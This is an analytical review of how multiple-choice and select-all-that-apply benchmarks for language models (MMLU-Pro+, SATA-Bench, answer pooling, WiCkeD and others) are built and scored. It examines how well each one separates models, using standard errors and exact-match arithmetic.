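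### What a pair option gives away

Picking the pair every time would also do surprisingly well on accuracy, because the pair is correct on 3,718 of the 7,871 questions that have one, or 47%. A respondent with no subject knowledge who did this and guessed randomly on the unchanged questions would score about 35% on the whole test, compared with a little over 10% for random guessing on MMLU-Pro.

The number of options can be another cue. In both published examples, the new correct answer appears both on its own and in the pair, so a true pair adds two options, while half-true and false pairs add only one. If all true pairs follow this pattern, any question with twelve options must have a true pair, because no MMLU-Pro question started with more than ten. About 83% of MMLU-Pro questions have ten options. If the same share of the questions given true pairs started with ten, about 3,100 of them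 could be answered by counting the options.

Rewriting a number creates another cue, because a respondent who can't solve the calculation can look for two options with the same value. The test's makers had a reason to write only the correct value twice. The respondent can just as easily reject pairs such as "Both 9 and 11 are correct", because the question can have only one numerical answer. MMLU-Pro+ keeps the original options, so it also keeps the shortcuts that Chandak and colleagues found in MMLU-Pro.

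The six models presumably made little use of the new cues, because their scores fell so far. But a model trained on this format could learn to use them, and 35% is a high floor for a test designed to discourage shortcuts.

### The case for the test

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues reasonably defend counting a true but incomplete choice as wrong. They argue that real problems often have more than one valid solution, and that a system that stops at the first may miss something important. They give the example of medical diagnosis, where new information should prompt a second look at an early conclusion. If a doctor asks which of several drugs could cause a symptom, and two of them could, naming only one is an incomplete answer. Questions like that would justify the strict answer key. The weakness is in the examples and the method of writing them, which often produced the same answer twice.

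The false and half-true pairs are also more useful than the published examples might suggest. They keep a model from learning that the "both" option is always right, and they let readers compare accuracy across questions that all have an extra option. The five models still did worst on these questions when the pair was true, so the longer list of options probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

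GPT-4o wrote options for a test that it then took, which risked biasing its score. The researchers argue that writing a second correct answer is a different task from answering the question, and that GPT-4o had no visible advantage. It had the largest drop of the five models in the table. This is good evidence against a bias in its favour, but it doesn't exclude a bias against it. In the grid search question, GPT-4o chose the answer it had written and lost the point, but three other models did the same.

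The researchers audited 100 each of the true, half-true and false pairs to check the quality of the new options, and also checked that they matched the style of the old ones. They don't say how many errors the audit found. Even if it found none among the true pairs, the error rate among all true pairs could still be as high as 3%, or about 110 questions.

Half-true pairs can have a different fault, inherited from MMLU-Pro. If MMLU-Pro marks a correct option as wrong, "Both X and Y are correct" may be the best answer even though the answer key rejects it. *BenchMarker*'s judges concluded that 22% of MMLU-Pro questions have more than one correct answer. If they were right, and each of those questions had one extra correct option among the nine marked wrong, about 50 of the 2,124 half-true pairs would actually be true. That is too few to explain the drops, but it would unfairly lower the pair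 identification ratio of a model that recognised those pairs as true.

### Use since 2024

MMLU-Pro+ is easy to run on newer models. According to release notes by Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, its lead researcher added it to *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, a widely used testing program from the research group EleutherAI. Its developers still maintain the program. In May 2026, Sutawika and colleagues released a fix for a fault that had placed the answers to worked examples in the user's part of the conversation.

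There appear to be no published MMLU-Pro+ scores for models from 2025 or 2026. In May 2026, the MMLU-Pro+ paper's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, listed no linked models or datasets. The best MMLU-Pro scores are now about 13 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reconstructed score. Nobody seems to have checked whether adding pairs of correct answers would separate the models now scoring close together at that level, or whether those models would all choose "Both 9 and 36/4 are correct".

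## Select-all-that-apply tests of language models

MMLU-Pro+ still has the model pick a single letter, whereas SATA-Bench, released in 2025, lets it select any number of options. Xu and colleagues at Amazon built SATA-Bench from six existing datasets and tested 27 models on it. As far as they know, it is the first benchmark made up entirely of select-all-that-apply questions.

### Turning labels into questions

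| Domain | What the model has to select | Questions | Options per question | Correct options (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | Answers to a question about a passage | 328 | 3–15 | 2.8 |
| Law | Subjects of an EU legal document | 311 | 15 | 5.3 |
| Biomedicine | Subject categories of a research article | 260 | 15 | 5.7 |
| Toxicity | Kinds of toxic language in a text | 255 | 8 | 2.6 |
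| News | Topics of a news report | 248 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Events | Kinds of event in a biotechnology news report | 202 | 6 | 2.6 |

Only the reading questions resemble an exam. The other five domains, which contain four-fifths of the questions, are labelling tasks. In one example, the model has to choose the topics of a news report about a tender for soft wheat in Bangladesh. The options are wheat, barley, grain, retail, money supply and sugar, and the answer key is wheat and grain.

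For law, news and events, the researchers picked the wrong options at random from labels that the original dataset hadn't attached to the document. The law dataset has 7,201 labels, so most random ones are far from correct. For toxicity and biomedicine, the options are the full list of 8 or 15 categories. To avoid a test full of easy options, the researchers measured the similarity in meaning between each question's right and wrong options, and sampled questions from ten bands of similarity. The average similarity was still low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 means identical, and law had the lowest at 0.14.

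They also removed near-duplicates, questions that were very easy or very hard to read, and questions containing vague words such as "several", "often" or "important". Five crowd workers rated the clarity of each remaining question. Three paid annotators then checked the answers to the 1,650 questions still left. Two judged each question independently, and the third settled disagreements. The final test has 1,604 questions.

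### High precision and low exact match

The prompt stated that each question had at least two correct answers and allowed the 20 larger models to reason before replying. The table includes nine of those models and a group of non-expert people.

| Respondent | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Right number selected | Selected minus correct (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.8% | 87.5% | 81.2% | 46.1% | −0.39 |
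| GPT-4.1 | 40.5% | 85.5% | 85.7% | 45.5% | −0.04 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.8% | 85.4% | 77.2% | 43.6% | −0.43 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 35.6% | 83.6% | 80.2% | 47.2% | −0.22 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35.6% | 87.0% | 77.2% | 44.4% | −0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.2% | 87.6% | 75.3% | 38.6% | −0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.2% | 86.2% | 75.3% | 36.3% | −0.39 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.2% | 84.6% | 72.4% | 33.5% | −0.57 |
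| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.9% | 89.6% | 60.6% | 22.1% | −1.12 |
| Non-expert people | 17.9% | 60.6% | 54.4% | 34.1% | −0.60 |

All 20 larger models had a precision above 80%, but none gave a fully correct answer to more than 42% of the questions. Much of that gap comes from the scoring rule, which requires an exact match. The questions have between nine and ten options on average, so a model that judged 91% of the options correctly, with independent mistakes, would get an exact match on about 42% of questions.

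Llama 3.1 70B and the human crowd workers both had an exact-match score of 17.9%, but for very different reasons. Nearly nine in ten of the options Llama selected were correct, but it missed many other correct options. The crowd workers both missed correct options and chose wrong ones. They earned 84 cents per question, could search the web and had to spend at least two minutes on each question, so their score is weak evidence of how an expert would do.

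### Too few options

Of the 27 models, 25 selected fewer options on average than were correct. This count bias was largest in biomedicine (1.7 too few options per question) and law (1.0 too few), the domains with more than five correct options per question. It averaged close to zero in news and toxicity. The researchers suspect that models select too few options because they are trained and tested mostly on questions with one right answer.

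A model can have no count bias and still select the wrong number of options on most questions. GPT-4.1 selected 0.04 options too few on average because its overcounts and undercounts nearly cancelled out. It chose the right number on 45.5% of questions, and its average error, counting both directions, was 0.85 options.

A respondent can select the wrong number of options without having trouble counting. If it considers each option separately and misses one correct option, it ends up with too few. On a question with nine options, four of them correct, a respondent that judges each option with 91% accuracy and has no preference for selecting or rejecting will judge all nine correctly 43% of the time and select the right number, four, 51% of the time. The figures for o3 are 42% and 46%, so its low rate of selecting the right number isn't evidence of a separate counting problem.

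### Telling the model how many answers are correct

Xu and colleagues tested several changes to the prompt or the question on three models. These are the average results.

| Version | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt, options labelled A, B, C | 33.0% |
| Options labelled 1, 2, 3 | 35.5% |
| Options labelled a, b, c | 30.7% |
| Five worked examples | 28.4% |
| Instruction to consider each option in turn | 30.5% |
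| Average number of correct options across the whole test | 27.3% |
| Actual number of correct options for the question | 54.0% |
| Question split into single-answer questions | 45.5% |

To make the split version, the researchers turned a question with three correct and six wrong options into three questions, each with one of the correct options and all six wrong ones. The model got credit only if it answered all three correctly.

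Telling the model how many options are correct turns the task into pick-N. The model then only has to rank the options correctly, without deciding how true an option must be to count. The split version requires the same ranking but spreads it over several replies, and the model can make a mistake in any of them, which may be why it scores lower on that version.

Stating the number of correct options cut the share of failed questions from 67% to 46%. This reduction overstates the role of the threshold, because the number is also a clue. A respondent who knows that exactly three of nine options are correct has 84 possible answers to choose from, compared with 502 for one who knows only that at least two are correct. On most of the questions that the models originally failed, either the model must have preferred a wrong option to a right one or the answer key must have been wrong. The researchers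 emphasise the failures that the number explains, and conclude that models can often identify individual correct answers but not how many there are.

The failure of the other prompts is less informative than it seems, because their instructions may have been contradictory. As printed in the paper, the prompts with worked examples and those for option-by-option reasoning begin with an instruction to choose the best of four answers. If the researchers used that wording, they asked for one answer and several answers at once. With both kinds of prompt, the number of options the model selected fell further short of the correct number.

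### Choosing one option at a time

The seven smallest models often gave replies that a program couldn't read. For these models, the researchers measured the probability that the reply would begin with each option's letter, and selected every option above a threshold. Those probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so a high probability for one option leaves little for the others. Some of the small models' tendency to select too few options therefore comes from this method.

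The researchers' alternative, Choice Funnel, selects the most probable option, removes it from the list and queries the model again with the remaining options. After the first selection, it adds "None of the above" to the list. It stops when the model chooses "None of the above", or when a single option has more than 90% of the probability, which the researchers interpret as a sign that it is the last correct one. It also corrects for the model's bias toward certain letters, which it measures by reordering the options on a tenth of the questions and checking which letters the model favours regardless of content.

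The researchers report that Choice Funnel improved exact match by 29.87% over asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option. This figure is the average relative gain for five models, excluding the two reasoning models. The five models' average score rose from 18.9% to 23.5%. Choice Funnel also needed 64% fewer model runs because it stops early instead of asking about every option.

The method also had a large effect on scores in this comparison. Microsoft's Phi-3 scored 3.0% with the probability threshold, 25.5% with yes-or-no questions and 29.3% with Choice Funnel. A small version of DeepSeek R1 selected too few options with the threshold, finding 46% of the correct ones. When asked about each option separately, it accepted almost everything, so its recall rose to 90% but its exact match fell to 0.1%.

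### Separation at the top

SATA-Bench's questions are certainly hard, but they don't separate the leading models well.

SATA-Bench has 1,604 questions, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Two models therefore need to be about 3.4 points apart for the difference to be significant. The top four (o3, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and a version of GPT-4o) are within 2.3 points of each other. The gap between first and fifth is 3.9 points, which gives a saturation index of 0.88 by Akhtar and colleagues' formula, the same as the corrected figure for GPQA Diamond in their data. When SATA-Bench came out, it was stagnant in their sense, meaning that its best scores were close together and far from the maximum.

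Differences further down are clearer. Llama 3.1 405B is 12 points ahead of Llama 3.1 70B, or about eight standard errors. But the three sizes of Claude 3, from the small Haiku to the large Opus, all scored between 35.6% and 36.5%, with Haiku and Opus one question apart. The researchers point out that larger and newer models tend to do clearly better on single-answer tests such as MMLU and ARC. The select-all-that-apply format seems to have removed a difference between these three models that single-answer tests could detect.

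### An ability or a convention

One explanation is that SATA-Bench measures a skill that single-answer tests miss. A moderator, for example, has to tag a post with every kind of abuse it contains, and a model that stops after the most obvious tag does this job badly however much it knows. On this view, an older model can beat a newer one because developers haven't been training models for this skill.

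If handling several correct answers is a single ability, models that do well on one multi-answer test should also do well on others. The only direct comparison available is evidence against this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 7.3 points on MMLU-Pro+, but GPT-4o leads by the same margin on SATA-Bench. The two tests used different versions of GPT-4o and cover different subjects, so this one result doesn't refute the idea of a single ability, but it is hard to reconcile with it.

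The other explanation is that much of the score depends on applying the same criteria as the answer key. The toxicity questions are the clearest example. An automated classifier scored each half of a text for several kinds of toxic language, and a category counted as correct if its two scores added up to more than 1.5. That cut-off produced the answer key, which annotators later checked. In the wheat example, a model that chooses "wheat" and leaves out "grain" as redundant gets no credit, even though it understands the report.

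The scores also fit this explanation. Claude 3 Haiku selected the right number of options slightly more often than o3, but when it did, it had the right options only about 76% of the time, compared with 91% for o3. Claude 3 Opus and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet were similarly close on the number of options, and when they got it right, they had the right options 80% and 87% of the time, respectively. In both pairs, the stronger model chose the right options more often once it had the right number. This comparison is fair only when models get the number right about equally often, since a model that does so mainly on easy questions would look better than it is.

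The answer key is also noisy. Annotators saw answers from four models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, which also have models on the leaderboard. They didn't know which model had given which answer, but the key to a disputed question could still have moved towards what those models tended to say. When the options were shuffled, Claude 3 Haiku's exact match fell by 24 points and its precision by 35, while Llama 3.1 405B lost only 4 points of precision. Haiku still selected about the same number of options. Haiku may depend heavily on the original order, but a drop that large could also be a scoring fault.

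I find the second explanation more convincing for the order of the leading models, and the first for the large gap between them and models such as Llama 3.1 70B. The results with the actual number of correct options would help settle this because they show how well each model ranks the options, whatever its threshold, but the paper gives only the average for three models.

### When the prompt asks for one answer

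Some under-selection comes from inconsistent prompt wording. SecEval, a cybersecurity benchmark, has 927 questions with several correct options. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found that its general instructions ask for the correct answers, while the wording of some questions suggests that there is only one. The eight models that gave readable replies chose a single option on 10.1% to 33.0% of the 927 questions, and each of those single-option replies scored zero under exact match.

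Other faults affected the scores even more. SecEval limited replies to five tokens (short pieces of text), but GPT-5.4's provider required a limit of at least 16, so every request to the model failed. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3% because the program read letters in the error messages as answers, and some matched the key. With the limit raised to 16, it scored 81.4%. After Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompts, limits and methods of reading answers, the new ranking of ten models barely correlated with the old one (0.03).

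SATA-Bench's main prompt doesn't have this conflict because it states that more than one answer is correct. Models still selected too few options, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation.

### Stricter formats on the same material

Two benchmarks from 2026 test the same models on the same material under a looser and a stricter condition, which comes closer to the comparison needed to justify multi-answer questions.

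*AbductionBench* (2026) tests whether models can choose the hypothesis that best explains some facts. Every model did worse when it could pick several hypotheses than when it had to pick exactly one. Qwen3.5-27B lost 4 points, Gemini 3.8 Flash between 4 and 7, GPT-5.6 Luna 9, and the smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, 28. Allowing several picks therefore changed the gap between some large and small models by more than 20 points, but the gaps among the larger ones by 5 at most. That agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which making guessing harder mainly separates weak models. Size isn't the only factor, since Qwen3.5-4B also lost between 4 and 7 points, less than GPT-5.6 Luna.

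*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) changed only the scoring, marking answers to 615 questions by a standard rule and by a stricter one called Complete Answer scoring. Under the stricter rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 88.4% to 49.6%, and GPT-4.1 from 80.7% to 32.4%. The gap between them more than doubled, from 7.7 points to 17.2, but its standard error grew too. Judging by the published confidence intervals of similar models, the gap is about 7 standard errors under the standard rule and, if each question counts as simply right or wrong, about 6 under the stricter one. As in the calculations on exact match, the stricter rule spread the scores out without making the models easier to tell apart.

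### Options that depend on each other

In some select-all tasks, the right choice of one option depends on the others, although the argument for the format assumes that a model can judge each option separately. *MMDM* (2026), a benchmark of decision-making, includes both kinds of task. All five models in its detailed comparison did best at choosing tools and skills, where each option's usefulness doesn't depend on the rest. They did much worse at planning under constraints and choosing the steps of a workflow, where they had to check that the selected options worked together. On 523 multi-answer questions that every model saw in full, the best score was 36.9%, with a standard error of about 2 points. Because performance varies by task, the mix of tasks affects a model's overall score, and two select-all tests can give different results because one includes more planning.

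On the multiple-choice paper of Japan's bar exam, candidates must similarly mark each of several statements as right or wrong, or choose the correct combination. Shin (2026), in *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*, gave GPT-4.1 the 2024 exam in its original form. The model answered 40.4% of the questions correctly and scored 67 points out of 175, below the pass mark of 93.

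Shin then trained two copies of the model on legal questions. The copy trained on 2,770 separate true-or-false statements from past exams reached 37.7% accuracy, slightly worse than before training. The copy trained on only about 380 whole questions, from the 2019 to 2023 exams, reached 46.8%. When that second copy also checked its own answers, it got 49.4% of the questions right and averaged 94.7 points, just enough to pass. Shin concludes that practice on isolated statements doesn't prepare a model to judge them together. But the reported percentages correspond to an exam of 77 questions, so the two trained copies were only seven correct answers apart. If the difference is real, some of it may come from practice with the answer format.

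Evidence from medical exams is harder to interpret. *Generative AI for Personalized Learning Platforms in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery Education*, a review of earlier studies, reports significantly poorer results on "MCQs" than on single-choice questions. But it also uses "MCQs" for questions with a single answer, so it isn't clear whether the poorer results come from questions with several correct answers.

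### Three expert tests in the Beam report

The most recent results come from Reflection, which released Beam, its first model with downloadable weights, in November 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 models with downloadable weights on three biology tests written by specialists, as part of its safety evaluation. Each question on the first two tests has four to ten statements. All three tests are scored by exact match, and each model took them three times.

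| Test | Questions | Best score | Beam's score and rank | Expert reference | Standard error of a score near 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 48.5%, eighth | 33% | 3.5 points |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text-only part | 107 | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 52.0%, tied for third | 21.1% | 4.8 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 61.0% (Beam) | 61.0%, first | 31% | 5.0 points |

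The best models score far above the experts but still have plenty of room to improve. The experts score low partly because exact match is so strict. If a typical virology question had seven statements and mistakes were independent, an expert who scored 21.1% would be judging about 80% of statements correctly, and GLM-5.2 about 92%. On the molecular biology and pathogen tests, the experts answered only questions matched to their own fields, so they didn't take quite the same test as the models.

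Exact match also counts other failures, such as refusals and formatting errors, as wrong answers. Reflection didn't record refusals separately on these tests, so a model that declines to answer a sensitive question scores the same as one that doesn't know. Some models copied a dollar sign from the prompt's template into their answers, which made clear selections unreadable to the scoring program, so Reflection removed the sign before scoring.

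The tests have too few questions to rank the models reliably. Scores on the molecular biology test ranged from 43.2% to 59.3%, so the best and worst models are about 3.3 standard errors apart, but five models scored within half a point of each other. On the pathogen test, all 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61.0%, and by the simple formula even the best and worst aren't significantly different. The formula somewhat overstates the error, since each score is an average of three runs and all the models answered the same questions. But Beam ranked eighth, then third, then first on three related tests with the same scoring rule, which is about what errors this large would produce. Beam and GLM-5.2 are 4.4 points apart on the virology test, and separating them would take about 980 questions, nine times as many as the test has.

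## Other ways to make the same questions harder

Writing a select-all-that-apply test requires checking whether each option is correct, and most of the tests written by experts have too few questions to rank the best models. Several research groups have tried changes that take less work, such as adding more options, asking several questions at once, or scoring more strictly. Each of their questions still has one correct answer, so the results also help show how much the number of correct options matters.

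### Pooling the options of several questions

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* introduced answer pooling in September 2026 as a way to turn an existing test into a matching exercise. Suppose a test has five questions about one article, with four options each. The model receives the article, the questions and a shuffled list of all 20 options, and assigns a different option to each question. Nobody has to write new options or change the answer key. But for each question, the model now has to reject the right answers to the other four as well as the wrong options written for that question.

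With $N$ questions and $M$ options, a guesser has $M$ choices for the first question, $M-1$ for the second, and so on down to $M-N+1$ for the last. Multiplying these gives $M!/(M-N)!$ possible assignments. Only one is correct, so the chance floor for the whole group is

$$\frac{(M-N)!}{M!}.$$

With five questions and 20 options, the chance of guessing every answer correctly is 1 in $20\times19\times18\times17\times16$, or about 1 in 1.9 million, compared with 1 in 1,024 for the five original questions. The chance of guessing a single question correctly falls from 25% to 5%.

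The correct option is on the list in both formats, so a model that recognises it should score the same in both. The paper therefore treats any loss as credit that the original format gave for ruling out options, and calls it the elimination credit:

$$\text{elimination credit} = A_{\text{multiple choice}} - A_{\text{pooled}},$$

where the two terms are a model's accuracy on the same questions in the two formats.

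Some of this credit is luck. Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest model on the reading test QuALITY, scored 70.4% with four options. A model that could answer 60.5% of the questions and guessed blindly on the rest would get the same score, and would get 62.5% with 20 options. Qwen scored 46.7% with 20 options, so fewer lucky guesses explain only about a third of its drop. The rest came from questions it had previously answered by eliminating options, or from new options it wrongly chose.

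### Who loses accuracy

The researchers converted eight benchmarks and tested 18 models. They tested 11 models on the text benchmarks and nine on those with images or video, including two tested on both. Every model lost accuracy on every benchmark it was tested on, but the size of the loss varied widely. The table shows six of the models tested on text.

| Model | QuALITY, original | QuALITY, pooled | MMLU-Pro, original | MMLU-Pro, pooled |
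|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.6% | 87.3% | 77.6% | 72.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.3% | 74.6% | 72.5% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7% | 69.0% | 56.1% | 44.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 56.2% | 76.5% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 42.6% | 25.0% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 3.2 points on QuALITY and 1.2 on MMLU-Pro. Grouping the questions differently could move a score by up to three points, so the researchers don't interpret smaller differences, such as the loss on MMLU-Pro.

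Pooling helps separate strong models from weak ones. On QuALITY, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 25 points to 46, or from about 19 standard errors to 31. The order also changed a little, because gpt-oss-120b lost more points than Gemma 3 12B and fell behind it.

Whether pooling helps distinguish the best models depends on the gap between the top two, which can be calculated from the published scores. The standard errors below use the simple formula, which does not account for any similarity between questions in a group.

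| Benchmark | Questions | Top-two gap, original (points) | Top-two gap, pooled (points) | In standard errors, original | In standard errors, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (long articles) | 1,500 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| RACE (school reading exams) | 380 | 0.5 | 6.6 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 11,868 | 12.2 | 16.4 | 26 | 33 |
| GPQA | 415 | 23.2 | 24.6 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 1,185 | 5.4 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
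| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 1,626 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical images) | 1,905 | 13.1 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| Video-MME (videos) | 2,691 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

The gap widened on six of the eight benchmarks, but it widened by more than three points only on RACE and MMLU-Pro. Relative to its standard error, the gap grew on five benchmarks and shrank on three.

RACE was the only benchmark on which the two best models were practically tied. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 96.3% and 95.8% on the original questions, and 92.9% and 86.3% on the pooled version. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the newer model, also leads on the other text benchmarks, so the pooled result is probably right. But the evidence is one pair of models on 95 groups of questions, and on QuALITY, which has four times as many questions, pooling barely separated the same pair any better.

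The researchers also switched reasoning off where they could and used the lowest setting for the gpt-oss models. That is why two Gemini models could be 12 points apart on MMLU-Pro, where the best reasoning models are within a fraction of a point of each other. A model that reasons could sort the 20 options by question and check its assignments against each other, which might remove much of the added difficulty. Nobody has published pooled scores for the leading models at full reasoning effort.

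### What else could lower a pooled score

A pooled prompt is long and asks for several answers, so a model could lose accuracy on it even if it never relied on elimination. To test this, the researchers kept the questions, the correct answers and the length of the list, but replaced every wrong option with a correct answer from an unrelated group. On QuALITY, the five models they ran themselves averaged 75.8% on the original questions, 59.6% on the pooled version and 84.2% with the unrelated options. A long list therefore does little to lower accuracy unless the wrong options are plausible.

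The researchers conclude that the longer format doesn't reduce accuracy at all. That conclusion is too strong, because unrelated options are much easier to reject, which could hide a drop in accuracy caused by the format. Qwen2.5-7B still got 24% of the questions wrong when nearly every wrong option was about a different article. Some of those mistakes may come from trouble with the matching task itself.

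Pooling also doesn't fully prevent elimination. On QuALITY, between 82% and 97% of a model's choices came from the four options originally written for the question, compared with 20% for random choices. If a question asks why a character left home, a model can often tell which options are reasons for leaving, which leaves it with something like the original question. The elimination credit may therefore understate how much models gain from elimination.

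A more serious problem for validity is that an option from one question may be a correct answer to another. Three models screened the QuALITY pools for this, and at least two of them named an extra correct option for 113 of the 1,500 questions (7.5%). Those questions affected 83 of the 300 groups. Gemini 3.6 Flash got every question right in 56.2% of the remaining groups, compared with 52.0% of all groups. If pooling lowers a strong model's score by only three or four points, faults like these could account for a good part of the drop.

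The researchers suggest that testers can keep making a pooled test harder by using larger groups. Most of the added difficulty comes from all-or-nothing scoring. As groups grew from three questions to six, the share of groups that Qwen3-32B got completely right fell from 34.8% to 9.0%, while its accuracy per question fell only from 69.5% to 63.9%. If its accuracy had stayed at 69.5% and its answers were independent, it would have gotten all six questions right about 11% of the time ($0.695^6$).

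### Lists of a hundred options

Adding wrong options to a single question is a simpler way to lengthen the list. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked five models to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing mistake. The wrong options are correct sentences, so they are easy to supply in large numbers. Three spell-checkers had to agree about every sentence. For each of the 30 sentences with mistakes and each list length, Lee and Son drew 1,000 random lists, once from the simpler half of their correct sentences and once from all of them.

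| Model | Simple sentences, 4 options | Simple sentences, 100 options | All sentences, 4 options | All sentences, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.98% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.5% | 98.1% | 97.3% | 71.7% |
| A.X-4.0 | 97.7% | 95.1% | 89.0% | 56.6% |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 98.9% | 80.0% | 92.6% | 21.2% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 99.8% | 71.4% | 81.2% | 14.0% |

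Adding 96 options widened the gap between the two Gemini models from 1.5 to 14.0 points with sentences of all kinds, but only from 0.5 to 0.9 points with simple sentences. The extra options therefore did little to separate these top models unless some were hard to judge.

The gap widens because the chance of being misled compounds with each added wrong option. If each wrong option misled a model independently, at the same rate in a list with 99 of them as in a short list with three, Gemini 3 Pro Preview would fall to about 67% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to about 41%. Both did much better than that, presumably because some mistakes are easy to find in any list and others are hard to find in every list.

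The 1,000 lists per sentence give a very precise measure of performance on these 30 mistakes, but a less precise one of performance on other mistakes. In the worst case, where each mistake is either always or never found, the standard error of the 14-point gap would be about 10 points. The true standard error is smaller, but Lee and Son found that scores varied far more between the 30 sentences than between lists.

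For the lowest-scoring models, the longer lists partly measured a preference for early options rather than spelling. HyperCLOVA X Think chose one of the first ten options 53 percentage points more often than the mistake appeared there, and EXAONE did so 31 points more often. Padding the prompts with irrelevant text had a limited effect on most of the models, so length alone doesn't explain the low scores. But HyperCLOVA's scores on the simple sentences varied by up to 47 points depending on the padding.

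Absurd options can also lower scores. Ivanov and Volkov (2025), in *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, added city names to four-option questions from WMDP-bio, a test of knowledge about hazardous biology. Models lost 9% to 13% of their original scores with ten options and 11% to 17% with 26. Anyone who can reject the cities still faces the same four options, so the extra difficulty has nothing to do with biology. The added cities also did little to separate the models, which all lost similar amounts. These were older models without extended reasoning, and a current one would probably ignore the cities.

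### Two questions, one answer

Ivanov and Volkov also asked eight models two questions at a time. In one version, each question kept its own options and the model replied with a two-digit number. In the other, the model chose from a single list of every combination of answers, so two four-option questions became one question with 16 options. Because the list includes all 16 combinations, respondents can't find the right one by counting how often each letter appears, a method that works on many combined-option questions.

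Scores fell in both versions, more for some models than others. GPT-4o mini solved only a third of the MMLU-Pro questions it had answered correctly one at a time. Some drop is inevitable if both answers must be right to earn credit, but the researchers still found drops on WMDP-bio when they calculated them per question, which removes this effect.

At least part of the drop on paired questions came from unfamiliarity with the format. After Ivanov and Volkov trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on pairs about a different subject, both models did better on the paired benchmarks, though still worse than on single questions. Four worked examples in the prompt made no significant difference. A developer could therefore use such training to improve a model's paired score without teaching it any more biology.

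Ivanov and Volkov then combined the two methods in a new version of MMLU, with pairs of questions and ten options each. Small models scored below 10%. Larger ones scored within about five points of their MMLU-Pro results on average, which the researchers present as a sign that old benchmarks can be made useful again with little effort. Similar scores don't show that the tests measure the same thing, though, and MMLU-Pro has since saturated too. Ivanov and Volkov expected reasoning models to do better on paired questions but didn't test any.

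### When the right answer may be missing

Another way to make elimination less effective is to sometimes leave the right answer off the list. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) replaces one randomly chosen option in each question with "None of the above", which becomes the correct answer if the option removed was the correct one. The number of options stays the same, so the expected score from random guessing does too.

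This doesn't work for questions that ask for the best answer, because removing that answer leaves the second-best as a reasonable choice. Elhady and colleagues trained a small model to recognise these questions, which made up about a fifth of MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and left them unchanged. The model identified nearly 99% of them in a hand-checked sample, so few of the altered questions should have this fault.

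The average score of 18 open-weight models on six benchmarks fell from 70.8% to 58.5%, but the models' scores were hardly any better separated. The gap between the two best models, both versions of Qwen2.5 72B, grew from 2.0 points to 3.3, but the range from best to worst shrank from 28.0 points to 26.1. Each model's drop typically varied by one or two points depending on which options happened to be replaced, so the wider gap between the top two could be due to chance.

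The method also changed the order of models lower in the ranking. Qwen2.5 7B originally scored 74.7%, about two points behind the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, but the gap grew to 12 points. Size isn't a reliable guide to whether this is an improvement. The wider gap fits the normal expectation that a larger model knows more, but Qwen2.5 14B stayed level with the same Llama model.

Elhady and colleagues tested 14 models on three versions of MMLU, with and without step-by-step reasoning. "None of the above" lowered scores by about the same amount in both cases, an average of 5.2 points with reasoning and 5.6 without it. The two models trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning lost only 2.0 and 2.5 points. If better reasoning reduces the drop, "None of the above" will add little difficulty for the strongest models.

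The pooling study tested newer models. It deleted the correct answers to two of the five questions in each QuALITY group and told the models to reply "none" where the answer was missing, but not how many were missing. The last column below combines the published rates into the share of all questions that a model handled correctly.

| Model | Right answer given when present | Answered anyway when it was missing | Replied "none" when it was present | Handled correctly overall |
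|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75.8% | 16.7% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.0% | 27.8% | 14.4% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 69.8% | 4.6% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.4% | 99.3% | 0% | 41% |

The three Gemini models gave the right answer equally often when it was among the options, but Flash-Lite answered most of the impossible questions, while Gemini 3.8 Flash answered very few. Seven of the eight open-weight models answered at least 87% of the impossible questions. On the overall measure, Gemini 3.6 Flash led Flash-Lite by 17 points, twice its lead on the ordinary pooled questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash's lead over Gemini 3.6 Flash stayed at about five points, so the change again mainly separated the lower-scoring models.

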